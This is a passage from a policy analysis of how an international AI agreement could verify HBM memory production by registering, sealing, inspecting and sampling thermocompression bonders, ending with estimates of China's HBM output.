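The first term in the formula should include only machines that can build the stack in question. For 12-high HBM3E, a count of every bonder at SK hynix in early 2025 would have been too high, because it would have included the dozens of ASMPT machines that reportedly did not work for that product. The Asia Business Daily likewise reports that SK hynix used only Hanmi's machines for 12-high HBM3E until early 2025.

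SK hynix had ordered roughly 120 bonders from Hanmi by June 2024. If "dozens" means 24, adding those to the count would have raised an estimate of the company's 12-high capacity by a fifth without any real increase in output.

But SK hynix later credited the machines with helping it mass-produce HBM3E, and TrendForce reported in December 2025 that about 25 of the bonders SK hynix was using for HBM4 came from ASMPT. SK hynix had ordered only seven more from ASMPT by then, in November, so most of the 25 probably belonged to the original batch. These machines reportedly could not build the previous generation of memory, but they seem to have been building HBM4 within about a year.

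A bonder that works well may also still be waiting for a customer's approval. Patel and colleagues write that SK hynix ordered machines from Hanwha before they had qualified for the process it uses to supply Nvidia. Qualification matters to a company that sells to Nvidia, but a state making memory for its own processors could accept more failures and start sooner.

If an owner says a machine is unusable, inspectors could leave it out of an estimate while its logs show no production, and add it back once it starts placing dies. An upper bound would normally still have to include the machine, because a software update or a new bond head might be enough to make it work.

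## Other products the bonders make, and other machines that can stack memory

Hundreds of TC bonders are used only for products other than memory, and some other machines may be able to stack memory. Counting those bonders only loosens an upper bound on memory output, but leaving out other machines that do stack memory can make the bound false.

### Intel's processor packaging

Patel reported in January 2022 that Intel owned nearly 300 TC bonders and that its new packaging plant in Malaysia would double that number. Intel used many of them on ordinary processors, for which a flip-chip bonder would have been good enough. An Intel packaging engineer explained that the processors were so valuable that avoiding faulty packages mattered far more than the cost of the machines.

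Counting these machines as memory bonders would cause a large error. At the illustrative rate of 518,000 good 12-high stacks per machine, 300 bonders would seem able to make 155 million stacks a year. That is more than the 125 million the whole world was forecast to ship in 2026, even though Intel does not make HBM.

Intel's bonders are different models from those memory makers buy. Intel developed its models jointly with its suppliers, and uses the same machine for standard packages, side-by-side dies and stacked dies. Patel adds that other firms used different machines to put memory on top of phone processors, and that those machines were not designed for high-power chips.

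Intel's packages now need connections about as closely spaced as those in HBM. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) describes a package that links dies with small silicon bridges. Intel has validated it with bumps 35 to 36 micrometres apart and is testing a spacing of 25 micrometres. Patel and colleagues give a spacing of about 40 micrometres for the vertical connections in HBM. If Intel still uses TC bonders for this work, the newest ones are probably accurate enough to stack memory.

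### Bonders for AI chip packages

2.5D packaging joins processor dies and HBM stacks on an interposer. As these assemblies grow, they become harder to heat in an oven without warping. According to an ASMPT article in Chip Scale Review (2023), ovens are unworkable for joining assemblies larger than six reticles to their substrates. A reticle is the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once, about 858 square millimetres. ASMPT's bonder for these larger assemblies has a redesigned heater and stage, because six reticles cover about 37 times the area of an HBM4 stack.

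Hanmi started to add 2.5D packaging bonders to its range in 2025. In 2026 it launched more models and found new customers:

- In March, Hanmi unveiled two packaging models, the 2.5D TC Bonder 40 and 120, separately from its Wide TC Bonder for memory, according to The Asia Business Daily.
- In June, it launched the FC Bonder 3.5, a flip-chip machine for foundries (firms that make chips for others) and contract packagers, according to Herald Business.
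- By September, it was supplying a Taiwanese foundry, where no Korean 2.5D packaging machine had previously qualified for mass production, ETNews reports.
- The same month, Li (2026), in *Hanmi Semiconductor reportedly lands first back-end foothold at Terafab*, reported a packaging-equipment order from Elon Musk's planned chip factory in the United States.

Hanwha is also diversifying. Fan expected it to start recording revenue in the third quarter from equipment that packages chips on large panels. As a growing share of a maker's revenue comes from other products, it becomes riskier to divide that revenue by the price of a memory bonder to estimate how many it sold.

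Hanmi makes different models for memory and for packaging. At a trade fair in October, it showed five 2.5D packaging systems alongside its TC Bonder 4 for HBM4, Chiang reports. ETNews explains that customers' dies and substrates now vary too much in size for one model to handle them all. ASMPT, however, sells its Firebird series for both processors and memory with TSVs, according to Eitan. Machines in the series may have different heads and stages, so an inspector could not tell from the name "Firebird" on a sales record what the machine was for.

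### Server memory and photonics

Of the bonders' other products, stacked server memory is the most similar to HBM. Some high-capacity modules contain stacks of ordinary DRAM dies joined by TSVs, and DKSH attributes rising demand for Hanmi's TC bonders to both HBM and DDR5, the memory in current servers. DKSH offers the same list of models for both. Switching a bonder from server memory to HBM would probably require only a new program and a tool that fits the die, plus a different stage if the server stacks sit on substrates rather than wafers. Memory makers own both kinds of line and already have engineers who can make the switch. An inspector should therefore count these bonders as HBM bonders when calculating an upper bound.

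Photonics is a smaller use so far. In co-packaged optics, the parts that turn electrical signals into light sit inside the processor's package. Ahmad and colleagues describe a test package from the chip designer Marvell with one processor die and six small electronic dies that work with optical chips embedded in the interposer. Hanmi's planned machines for AI packages would also handle co-packaged optics, and Digital Today reports that Hanmi intends to sell them to foundries and contract packagers in China and Taiwan. A bonder that places small dies on a wafer-sized interposer should be easier to convert to HBM production than one built for very large dies.

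### Converting a packaging bonder to HBM

A factory that wanted to convert a packaging bonder would have to change several parts of the machine:

- **Head:** The tool that grips the die has to match the size of a memory die and hold it flat without cracking it. The heater may also need replacing, since one built for a large processor may heat and cool too slowly.
- **Stage:** HBM makers build stacks on a wafer of base dies, while many packaging bonders work on substrates. ASMPT says its TC bonders evolved from placing chips on substrates to placing them on wafers, so its older machines may lack a suitable stage.
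- **Die supply:** The machine has to peel dies as thin as 30 micrometres off the tape. It also needs a way to apply flux if the factory does not use film.
- **Software:** Engineers have to set the temperature, force and alignment for every layer, because heat passes differently through a stack as it grows.

The factory would then have to requalify the machine by building and testing stacks until enough of them worked. This could take longer than replacing the parts. Even ASMPT's memory bonders seem to have taken about a year at SK hynix to go from their reported failure to wide use. A packaging bonder would probably take at least as long to reach commercial yields, though a state willing to waste dies could start earlier.

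Inspectors could exclude packaging bonders from an estimate of current output, but they would have to include them in a bound that must hold for several years. For a bound on the next few months, they could exclude machines with unsuitable stages if they were sure the owner had no conversion parts.

### Stacking memory with flip-chip bonders

SK hynix's MR-MUF process forms the final joints in an oven after the dies have been placed, so a precise flip-chip bonder might be able to place them. It could not replace a TC bonder in the film process that Samsung and Micron use, which needs heat and force at every layer.

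The best evidence is the 8-high stack that Lee and colleagues built with MR-MUF, placing the dies without pressure. Their samples passed 1,000 temperature cycles between −55 and 125 °C, about six weeks at 150 °C, and tests in hot, humid air. Molten solder also tends to pull a slightly misplaced die into line, so placement need not be as precise. But Lee and colleagues do not name the machine or give a yield, so their results show that the method works, but not that a flip-chip bonder can do it cheaply.

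SK hynix probably used TC bonders even for its 8-high products. According to Asia Business Daily, Hanmi was selling an "hMR Dual TC Bonder" for HBM3 in 2022. "MR" presumably stands for mass reflow. Also in 2022, Patel wrote that TC bonding had become mandatory for stacks of eight or more dies. He may have meant the machine rather than the way the joints form, which would reconcile his account with Lee and colleagues' paper. SK hynix may have chosen TC bonders for their accuracy or yield, so its choice does not prove that a cheaper machine would fail.

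A flip-chip bonder is much less likely to work for 12-high stacks. Patel says the dies in SK hynix's 12-high HBM3 are 30 micrometres thick. SK hynix says they are 40% thinner than those in the 8-high version, which implies that the 8-high dies are about 50 micrometres thick. The thinner dies are only about a fifth as stiff, and an ordinary flip-chip bonder cannot provide the burst of heat that SK hynix uses to hold them flat. Adding a fast heater to the head would effectively turn it into a TC bonder.

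The 16-high HBM4 that SK hynix showed in January 2026 also has dies 30 micrometres thick, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix May Stick With MR-MUF for HBM4 16-High* (2026). Plain flip-chip placement is therefore plausible only for stacks of about eight dies. Such stacks are still useful, since each can hold 24 gigabytes.

Patel's 2022 figures show why a state might try it.

| | TC bonder | Flip-chip bonder |
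|---|---|---|
| Dies per hour | 500 to 1,000 | 3,000 to 10,000 |
| Price | About $1.25 million | About $450,000 |
| Price per die placed per hour | $1,250 to $2,500 | $45 to $150 |

The flip-chip bonder provides the same placement capacity for between an eighth and a fiftieth of the price. Its advantage in HBM would be smaller, because dipping dies in flux and aligning them precisely take time. The next table assumes the lowest of Patel's flip-chip rates, 3,000 dies an hour, with the machine running 80% of the time and making 8-high stacks.

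| Success per die | Good stacks per machine per year | Dies used per good stack |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.42 million | 8.7 |
| 95% | 1.74 million | 12.1 |
| 90% | 1.13 million | 18.6 |

Even at 90% success, the machine makes more good stacks than the 808,000 from a TC bonder that places 1,000 dies an hour with 99% success. But it uses more than twice as many dies per good stack. A state short of memory wafers would therefore care more about yield than about the bonder's speed or price.

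At 99% success, five flip-chip bonders could make 10 million stacks a year. At a quarter of the assumed speed, the same output would take 17. Inspectors would have trouble picking out so few machines, because chip packagers use flip-chip bonders for many products. Some newer models also suit the work better than a general-purpose machine. Hanmi's FC Bonder 3.5, for example, places dies on wafers and accepts panels up to 340 millimetres across, larger than a standard 300-millimetre wafer.

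The ovens would not reveal such a factory either, since Patel says they are very cheap and can serve many bonders. Some suppliers do make ovens specifically for memory, though. Asia Business Daily's *STI Secures Equipment Order for 4th Generation HBM3* reports that an unnamed global chip company ordered such equipment from the Korean firm STI. The compound that fills the gaps may be harder to obtain. SK hynix has had an exclusive agreement with the Japanese supplier Namics for its MR-MUF material, but TrendForce reports that the agreement is close to expiring.

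### Hybrid bonding

A hybrid bonder places dies at room temperature, and later heating above 200 °C joins their copper pads, according to ServeTheHome's account of SK hynix's talk. Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026) gives rates of about 1,600 dies an hour for Applied Materials and Besi's Kinex system and nearly 2,000 for Besi's own machines. HBM makers have repeatedly put off using hybrid bonders. Patel and colleagues describe plans slipping from HBM4 to HBM4E, as a looser height limit let makers keep using solder bumps. TrendForce's *Hybrid Bonder Market Could Hit $2B by 2028* (2025) cites a forecast that half of HBM production would use hybrid bonding by 2028, but Counterpoint Research's *Hybrid Bonding Expands from Logic to Memory* (2026) expects mass adoption only with HBM5 in 2029 or 2030. Price may also discourage buyers, since TrendForce's *Samsung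 Reportedly Builds Hybrid Bonding Mass Production Line* (2026) puts a Besi machine at about 6 billion won, roughly twice the price of competing products.

Once hybrid bonding arrives, a count of TC bonders could soon miss a lot of memory. The roughly 50 hybrid bonders that Samsung plans to install could place up to 876 million dies a year at 2,000 an hour each. That is more than half of the 1.5 billion dies forecast to ship in HBM worldwide in 2026. The line will also make logic chips, and Samsung does not expect large-scale production until around 2030, so its memory output should be far lower for some years. But inspectors would have to include hybrid bonders in an upper bound as soon as the machines could stack memory. They would also have to keep counting the old TC bonders, which could still make shorter stacks.

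### Defining a registrable machine

An agreement could define the machines it covers by what they can do or by what their owners do with them. A definition by specification might read:

> A machine that can place a die to within 3 micrometres, press it with at least 10 newtons, and heat it by at least 100 °C a second.

The thresholds are only illustrative. They would cover typical TC bonders for the film process and most of those that package processors. They might also cover laboratory equipment. The HKUST Electronic Packaging Laboratory's *Equipment* page lists a manual bonder accurate to 0.5 micrometres that presses with up to 200 newtons and reaches 400 °C. It would qualify if it heats fast enough, but it accepts substrates only 50 millimetres square for thermocompression and could never mass-produce HBM. Limiting the definition to automatic machines that accept whole wafers would exclude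 the manual bonder, but also substrate bonders that a factory could convert.

The same definition leaves out flip-chip bonders without heated heads, and hybrid bonders, which place dies cold. It could also miss systems that use a laser for heat. The force threshold might exclude Hanmi's low-force models, which seem well suited to SK hynix's process. A maker could avoid registration by rating a machine at 3.1 micrometres instead of 3. Product names would not reliably identify TC bonders, since Toray Engineering's distributor sells a "flip chip bonder" with the 2-micrometre accuracy of a TC bonder.

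A definition by use might instead read:

> Any machine that its owner uses, or has used in the past two years, to place or join DRAM dies in a stack.

This definition covers flip-chip, hybrid and laser machines on a memory line, whatever their technology. It wrongly includes bonders that only stack server DRAM, but that may be an advantage because they are so easy to convert to high-bandwidth memory. Its main weakness is that it leaves out new machines still in storage and packaging bonders that could switch to memory later. It also depends on the owner's declaration, which inspectors would have to check at the factory.

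| Machine | Could it stack HBM? | Covered by specification | Covered by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC bonder on an HBM line | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| New TC bonder in storage | Yes | Usually | No |
| TC bonder for server DRAM | Probably, with small changes | Usually | Yes |
| TC bonder for processors | Probably, after conversion | Usually | No |
| Flip-chip bonder placing memory dies | Perhaps up to 8-high | No | Yes |
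| Flip-chip bonder in a processor plant | Perhaps up to 8-high | No | No |
| Hybrid bonder on a memory line | Yes | No | Yes |

The specification is the better starting point for an upper bound because it covers machines before their owners use them for memory. The parties could drop the force threshold, add hybrid and laser bonders by name, and record each machine's declared use so that inspectors could separately estimate current output. They could also require owners to register any other machine that stacks DRAM.

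That would still leave out flip-chip bonders in ordinary packaging plants. Registering all of them would burden a large part of the chip industry and produce an upper bound too loose to be useful. If the parties left them out, they could rely on the count only for stacks too tall for those machines to build, probably 12-high and above. To limit 8-high stacks, they would need to measure something else, such as the supply of memory wafers with TSVs.

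## How a register of bonders would work, and how machines could leave it

Once the parties have agreed which machines to register, they have to track each one from the factory to the scrapyard. The register collects reports on the same machine from firms that keep separate records, so that a false report is likely to conflict with a true one. Published proposals for AI agreements contain most of the measures such a register needs, but they apply them mainly to chips and to lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers.

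### What existing proposals cover

Baker describes a hypothetical agreement under which states would report the location and unique identifier of every advanced AI chip and of every machine that makes such chips. Inspectors would look for undeclared machines inside a declared factory by searching the production areas, comparing the building with its declared layout to check for secret rooms, and watching what enters and leaves. They would look for secret factories using national intelligence, suppliers' sales records and short-notice visits to suspicious sites. Baker describes the agreement to show that verification is feasible and does not recommend it as policy.

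Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, come closest to the idea of counting bonders. They suggest that inspectors could bound a factory's chip output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. They expect owners to evade this by hiding some of their manufacturing capacity.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds a chain of custody, in which firms document each transfer and each period of storage. It estimates that a system for tracking chipmaking materials and equipment would take one to three years to set up, and leaves the details to later work. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists restrictions on equipment and inspections of chip factories, again with lithography machines as the example. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare,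 only two include export controls on factory equipment and only three include factory inspections.

None of these proposals singles out bonders, so a bonder register would extend them. The best model for its rules is the chip register in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which also calls for monitoring HBM production. Each party would list the location, type and serial number of its chips, update the list at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any of them. A broken chip would count as working until a central body certified its destruction.

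The draft is stricter about selling chipmaking equipment. Even a sale between two parties to the treaty would need the consensus of its executive council, because the equipment can make chips for much longer than the few years a chip is useful.

### One machine's path through the register

Suppose a South Korean firm builds a bonder for a memory plant in another country. The table shows who would report each event and what inspectors could check the report against.

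| Event | Who reports it | What inspectors compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly | The maker | Their own count at the factory |
| Sale | The maker or its distributor | The buyer's purchase record |
| Shipment | The maker | Customs data, or the buyer's receipt if the machine stays in the country |
| Installation | The owner | The report of the engineers who installed it |
| Inspection | The inspectors | The location in the register |
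| Move | The owner, in advance | A report from the new site |
| Resale | The seller and any broker | The new owner's report |
| Scrapping | The owner | Their own record of the destruction |

The maker's factory is the best place to start the register, because every new machine passes through it. Evertiq's *Hanmi opens new plant to boost output of dual TC bonders* describes a clean room with space to assemble and test about 50 machines at a time. A few inspectors there could record each machine's serial number, model and number of heads before it left.

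An owner could copy a machine's serial number or move its serial plate to another machine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that basic serial numbers would not stop a determined cheat even on chips. Inspectors could instead attach a numbered seal that shows tampering. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has more than 23,000 seals in place, according to Scher and colleagues. That is about 20 times the highest estimate of how many memory bonders exist.

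The seal should go on the frame, since owners replace many of the other parts. DKSH says that Hanmi's bonders use an iron casting to improve precision and reduce vibration, and replacing that casting would mean rebuilding most of the machine. Each bond head would need its own number, because the heads largely determine how much the machine can produce.

Distributors would have to report too, because if one buys a bonder and resells it, the maker's records may list only the distributor. DKSH offers Hanmi's machines, and Spirox sells Toray's in Taiwan.

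A central body would then match the reports by serial number. If the maker reported shipping machine 417 on 3 March, the plant might have 30 days to confirm its arrival. If it did not, inspectors would ask both firms where the machine was. An arrival without a matching shipment would suggest an unregistered machine, and the same number at two sites would suggest a copied seal. The United States does something similar for arms exports. Wasil and colleagues describe its Blue Lantern programme, in which officials can check a deal before licensing it, before shipment and after delivery.

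Matching the maker's records against the buyer's works best when the two are independent firms in different countries, since both need accurate records for payment, tax and warranty claims. If they belong to the same group, as SEMES and Samsung do, or answer to the same government, inspectors would have to rely on their own count at the factory.

Some changes do not involve the sale of a machine. DirectIndustry's *Automatic packaging machine APAMA C2W* describes a Kulicke & Soffa model that owners can upgrade from flip-chip work to thermocompression. A register that recorded only new TC bonders would miss these conversions, so makers would also have to report sales of upgrade kits and heads.

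An owner could also report a bonder as scrap, then use its heads, cameras and stage to build or repair another. Under a rule like the draft treaty's, the machine would stay in the count until inspectors had watched the owner destroy it, and the owner would need permission to reuse the parts. Destroying a bonder's frame and heads would probably be enough.

### What placement logs would add

The register lists the number and location of machines but not what they produce. The machines could supply much of that information. Optional features of Besi's 8800 TC advanced include tracking of individual components, maps of where each die was placed on a wafer or substrate, and a standard link that sends process data to the factory's computers.

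With these logs, inspectors could check a declaration of output. Suppose a bonder's log shows 7 million placements in a year, all in 12-high stacks. The machine must have started about 584,000 stacks. If the factory declares 400,000 good ones, it is claiming that nearly a third failed, and inspectors could ask to see the other 184,000. At the size of SK hynix's HBM4 stack, they would take up about 20 litres, so the factory could easily keep them. If it could not show them, it might have sold working stacks in secret.

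Logs would also help explain why a machine had been idle. Besi specifies uptime above 95%, so if a well-maintained machine was idle for 40% of the year, breakdowns would probably account for little of that time. A shortage of dies or orders would be a more likely cause.

Memory makers would have good reasons to refuse, because the same log contains the yield of each product, the time spent on each die, and the date each new product started. It may also contain the recipe, since Besi's machine can use a different bonding profile for each layer of a stack and monitor every process variable. Hanmi and Hanwha are in court over details as small as the colour of an inspection light, and a memory maker would be very unlikely to give a rival state's inspectors the temperature and force for all 12 layers.

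The parties could agree to share less. The owner might report only how many dies each machine placed on each layer each day. Inspectors could use those counts to calculate how many stacks the machine started and how tall they were. The counts would still reveal yield when combined with declared output, so makers might insist that inspectors see the numbers on site and take away only a yes-or-no answer.

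The owner could also falsify the log. Besi's bonder runs on a Linux computer with a hard disk and USB storage, and the owner has physical access to them. Baker suggests fitting chipmaking machines, or their power supplies, with separate instruments to monitor production. This idea suits TC bonders because a bond head that forms joints heats and cools once for every die. A sealed meter on the heater's power supply might be able to count these heating pulses without recording the recipe. Tacking needs less heat, so its pulses would be smaller, and someone would have to test whether the meter could still detect them.

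### The comparison with Iran's centrifuges

The 2015 deal between Iran and six world powers limited the number of centrifuges and the supply of parts for new ones. For ten years, Iran could enrich uranium with 5,060 first-generation centrifuges at Natanz and keep another 1,044 at Fordow, but not use those for enrichment. Iran put thousands of others into storage under IAEA monitoring.

For 20 years, Iran was also to declare its stock of rotor tubes, the fast-spinning cylinders inside a centrifuge, and of the bellows that connect them. Inspectors could count and number these parts. Iran also had to declare the machines that made them. These rules made a secret enrichment plant harder to build, because Iran would have needed a second, hidden supply of rotors.

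The bond head is the closest equivalent to the rotor. It contains the fast heater and force control that distinguish a TC bonder from an ordinary placement machine, and few firms make it. If inspectors numbered heads at the factory, they could catch flip-chip machines upgraded to TC bonders and new bonders that a state had assembled around imported heads.

Iran's centrifuges belonged to one state programme and did one job, so an undeclared centrifuge was evidence of a violation. Bonders, by contrast, are commercial products with several legal uses, so a bonder in an unexpected building may belong to a packaging firm that has never made memory.

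The world probably has 700 to 1,000 memory bonders, far fewer than the 6,104 centrifuges that Iran alone could keep installed. But the bonders are spread over many plants, firms and countries, and each one matters more because it can build stacks by itself, whereas centrifuges enrich uranium in linked groups of well over a hundred. At the average output implied by the world fleet, ten missing bonders could make 1.25 million to 1.8 million stacks a year.

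Iran's case also shows the damage that a lapse in monitoring can do. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in 2021 Iran ended most of the extra monitoring. The IAEA later reported that it had lost track of how many centrifuges and rotors Iran had made and could not restore that knowledge. A lapse in a bonder register might do less damage, because foreign makers would still have their sales and service records. Those records would not cover machines that a state built at home.

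### What random checks can find

Inspectors may not be able to check every bonder on every visit, but a random sample can reveal a fairly small gap. Suppose a state has declared 300 machines and 10 of them are not where the register places them. Inspectors choose 60 of the 300 at random. They miss the gap only if all 10 absent machines are among the 240 they did not choose:

chance of missing the gap = 240/300 × 239/299 × … × 231/291 ≈ 10%

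They therefore have a chance of about 90% of finding at least one machine missing. The next table gives the chance for other numbers.

| Machines missing out of 300 | 30 checked | 60 checked | 150 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 27% | 49% | 88% |
| 5 | 41% | 68% | 97% |
| 10 | 66% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 89% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Baker gives a general formula for the number of checks that inspectors need. For a single round, it is:

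checks = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N)

Here p is the desired chance of detection, M is the number of missing items and N is the number on the list. For p = 90%, M = 10 and N = 300, the result is 68 checks. This is higher than 60 because the formula allows inspectors to pick the same machine twice, so it slightly overestimates the number of checks needed.

A second round of inspections raises the chance of detection to 99% if the same 10 machines stay missing and inspectors draw a new sample of 60 each round. If only one machine were missing, they would need 11 rounds for at least a 90% chance of detecting it.

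These figures assume that the owner cannot predict which machines the inspectors will choose, move a machine from one site to another during the visit, or make a convincing copy of a seal. They also assume that inspectors can choose machines freely across the whole country, but in practice they might have to choose a plant first. If the 300 bonders are split equally among five plants and all 10 missing ones belong to the same plant, checking all 60 machines at one randomly chosen plant gives only a 20% chance of discovering that any are missing, compared with 90% when the 60 are chosen from the whole country. The inspectors would do better to check 12 machines at each plant on the same day.

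With so few bonders, inspectors could also check them all from time to time. By Baker's rough estimate, the IAEA examines 140,000 items a year, so reading the seals on 300 machines would be a small job. The main obstacle would be getting into clean rooms where memory makers keep their trade secrets.

Even a complete check of declared machines provides no information about undeclared ones. If a state declares 300 bonders and runs another 100 in an undisclosed building, inspectors will find all 300 in place and have no reason to suspect that there are more. The percentages in the table apply only to machines on the state's own list, from which the inspectors drew their sample.

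Baker describes how the IAEA's older system of nuclear inspections, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly failed to find secret ones. The agency has investigated sites in four states that turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In three of those states, Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from national intelligence agencies.

Inspectors could catch some undeclared bonders by drawing their sample from the makers' delivery records instead of the owner's declaration. If makers had delivered 340 machines to a state that declared 300, the other 40 would already be on the inspectors' list. Inspectors could also walk through declared plants and check that every bonder they saw had a seal. These methods would still miss bonders that the state had built itself, bought through a front company abroad, or acquired before reliable records began.

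### How easily a bonder can move

A bonder weighs a few tonnes and would roughly fill a delivery van. Besi's takes up 3.6 cubic metres. Semiconductor Directory's *APAMA PLUS-W* lists a larger Kulicke & Soffa machine at 2.75 by 1.86 by 2.19 metres, or 11.2 cubic metres.

Neither listing gives a weight, but figures for other automatic bonders allow a rough estimate. Yaskawa (2020) lists three models at 1.5 to 2.1 tonnes, and DirectIndustry lists a TDK flip-chip bonder at 2 tonnes. These four machines weigh about 420 to 790 kilograms per cubic metre. At the same density, Besi's bonder would weigh roughly 1.5 to 3 tonnes and the APAMA PLUS-W 5 to 9 tonnes. A moving crew could load either onto an ordinary lorry.

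Almost any lorry that delivers to a memory plant could carry a bonder, which makes the plant's gates hard to guard. Under a 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could keep watch outside certain former missile factories. Scher and colleagues explain that the inspectors could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. Few vehicles are that large, but inspectors at a memory plant would have to look inside many lorries or put cameras where the bonders stand.

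The new site would need some preparation, though less than a chip factory does. CAE Online's *Used TORAY FC 3000WS #9236573 for sale*, an advertisement for a 2013 thermocompression machine, specifies:

- a class 10,000 clean room, which may have up to 10,000 particles of half a micrometre or more in each cubic foot of air;
- a temperature of 20 to 26 °C and humidity of 40 to 70%;
- a floor that can bear 14,500 newtons per square metre, or about 1.5 tonnes;
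- very little vibration.

A solid ground floor in an industrial building should be strong enough, and many electronics and medical-device firms have clean rooms of this class. Modern HBM has much narrower gaps between dies, so a producer would probably want cleaner air to get good yields.

Electricity use would not reveal the site either. Yaskawa's bonders take three-phase power at about 200 volts and up to 30 amps, or roughly 10 kilowatts each, so ten machines would draw about 100 kilowatts. TC bonders may need more because of their heaters. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a 100-kilowatt load is no larger than that of an ordinary mid-size business, of which there are millions. The clean room's air conditioning would add to the load without making it distinctive.

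It is less certain how soon a machine could work again after a move, because makers do not seem to publish the time. Removing the machine, levelling it at the new site and calibrating it might take a week or two. The owner would then have to build and test stacks, which could take several more weeks, or months if a customer had to approve the result. To shorten setup, Besi has designed its bonder to calibrate itself and to let owners transfer recipes and alarm settings between machines. A team that already had a working recipe for the same model could therefore restart much sooner than one developing a new process.

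This delay discourages an owner from hiding bonders whenever inspectors visit, since it would lose days or weeks of production with each move. Short notice of inspections would also make hiding them harder. Baker reports that stronger nuclear safeguards cut the notice for some inspections from 24 hours to 2. An owner might load several bonders onto a lorry in 24 hours, but it would struggle to disconnect and pack them in 2. The delay is less of a deterrent to moving bonders permanently, because the owner loses production only once.

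### Used machines and machines sold before the register

Bonders are also sold second-hand. The 2013 Toray machine that CAE Online advertised can stack dies, works with 300-millimetre wafers and non-conductive film, and places dies to within 2 micrometres. It is semi-automatic and takes 6 seconds per die, so it can place at most 600 an hour. The thinnest die it accepts is 50 micrometres, which is about right for 8-high HBM but too thick for current 12-high products. CAE Online has also listed another Toray bonder, in *Used TORAY FC 3000L2 #9301158 for sale*.

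The two advertisements show that a buyer can get a machine capable of basic stacking without going to the maker, but they are not enough to measure the size of this market. The parties could require brokers and online marketplaces to report such sales, as distributors would have to. A private sale between two firms would be harder to catch, but the seller would still have to explain the machine's absence at the next inspection.

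Some bonders have never been in a memory factory. C2MI's *Toray FlipChip Bonder* describes an automatic machine at a Canadian packaging laboratory that can bond dies onto 300-millimetre wafers by thermocompression. One machine matters little to world output, but a register that began with the customer lists of the big memory makers would omit it.

Thermocompression bonders have been on sale for more than a decade. Toray's machine dates from 2013, and Kulicke & Soffa launched one for stacked chips in September 2014. If a register started in January 2027, every memory bonder now in use would predate it. At the 2026 rate of sales, makers would need about five years to deliver as many new machines as already exist.

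The parties would therefore need a starting inventory, and its accuracy would limit the accuracy of every later count. Owners would declare their machines, makers would disclose their sales records, and inspectors would compare the two. The draft treaty gives parties 120 days to do this for large groups of chips. There are far fewer bonders to find, so 120 days might be enough for them too, at least in states that cooperate.

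Suppose the ledgers show that makers delivered 340 bonders to a state, and the state declares 300. It has export papers for 10 of the other 40 and proof that it scrapped 15, but it can't account for the remaining 15. Some of these may be old machines that a firm scrapped without keeping records. An estimate of output could exclude most of them, but an upper bound has to treat all 15 as working machines at an unknown location. This raises the bound by 5%, and the increase stands until someone finds the machines or proof of their destruction.

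The ledgers will have gaps. Makers have changed names and owners, some sales went through distributors, and a buyer may have moved a machine abroad years ago. Letting owners declare forgotten machines without penalty for a limited period would probably recover some of them. After that, the number of old machines could only fall, as long as the register covered every import and every bonder built at home.

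### Parts and service

A hidden bonder still wears out. If a two-head machine bonds 1,000 dies an hour at 80% utilisation, each head completes 3.5 million bonding cycles a year, and in the film process each cycle heats and cools it by well over 100 °C. Besi advertises its bonder as having a tool holder that resists thermal stress, better electrical contacts for the heated tool, and quick maintenance, which suggests that the holder and contacts wear most. An owner also needs a new tool whenever the die size changes.

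Inspectors could compare orders for replacement parts, such as heaters, with the register. If a plant has registered 20 bonders but buys as many heaters as 30 would normally need, it may be supplying undeclared machines elsewhere. But it may instead be running its declared machines hard, using a hotter process or stocking up on spares, so the orders would justify little more than a visit. Bonder makers would have to supply figures on normal wear, which they probably have from their service contracts.

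Visits by the maker's engineers are stronger evidence, because an engineer who repairs a machine can read its seal. Given how much SK hynix depended on Hanmi's engineers, a state that secretly ran new bonders at full speed would probably have trouble within months without such visits.

Before hiding any machines, though, the state could prepare for this by training its own engineers, stocking up on heaters and tools, and buying spare bonders to take apart. It could also run the hidden machines slowly or accept worse yields. Older models would be easier to maintain because more people know them and used parts are available. Local workshops could learn to copy simple parts, such as the tools that grip the die, long before they could build a whole bonder.

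Makers could make hidden bonders more dependent on them by selling software that needs a new key every few months to keep working, and issuing each key only after an inspector has confirmed the machine's location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses similar licences for AI chips and doubts that versions for current chips would withstand a state's attempts to break them. A bonder's licence would be easier to defeat, because the owner could replace the machine's entire control computer.

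A bonder in storage needs no replacement heaters, service visits or software keys. If a state only wanted a reserve of machines for the day it left the agreement, it could store them before the register began and leave no service records. The makers' old sales records would offer the best chance of finding them.

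## What a bonder count says about China's memory output

The most detailed forecast of Chinese HBM production is about 2 million stacks in 2026. Building them would take 3 to 38 bonders, depending on how well the bonders run. Chinese firms could have bought that many bonders from abroad without any public record, and Chinese packaging companies may already own more for other products.

### The producers and their bonding methods

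CXMT leads China's HBM effort but is behind schedule. It planned to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *CXMT adopts SK Hynix's MR-MUF tech to close China's HBM gap*. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reports that CXMT missed its target for the first half of the year. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume in late November.

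CXMT has since turned to the next generation, HBM3E. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, relays a Reuters report of 28 October that the company expected to begin limited production within two months. Reuters' sources said that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's chips were usable, compared with about 70% at SK hynix, and that its HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's older HBM3. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* describes CXMT as already making HBM3E in small quantities, which may refer to the samples it had sent to Chinese chip designers.

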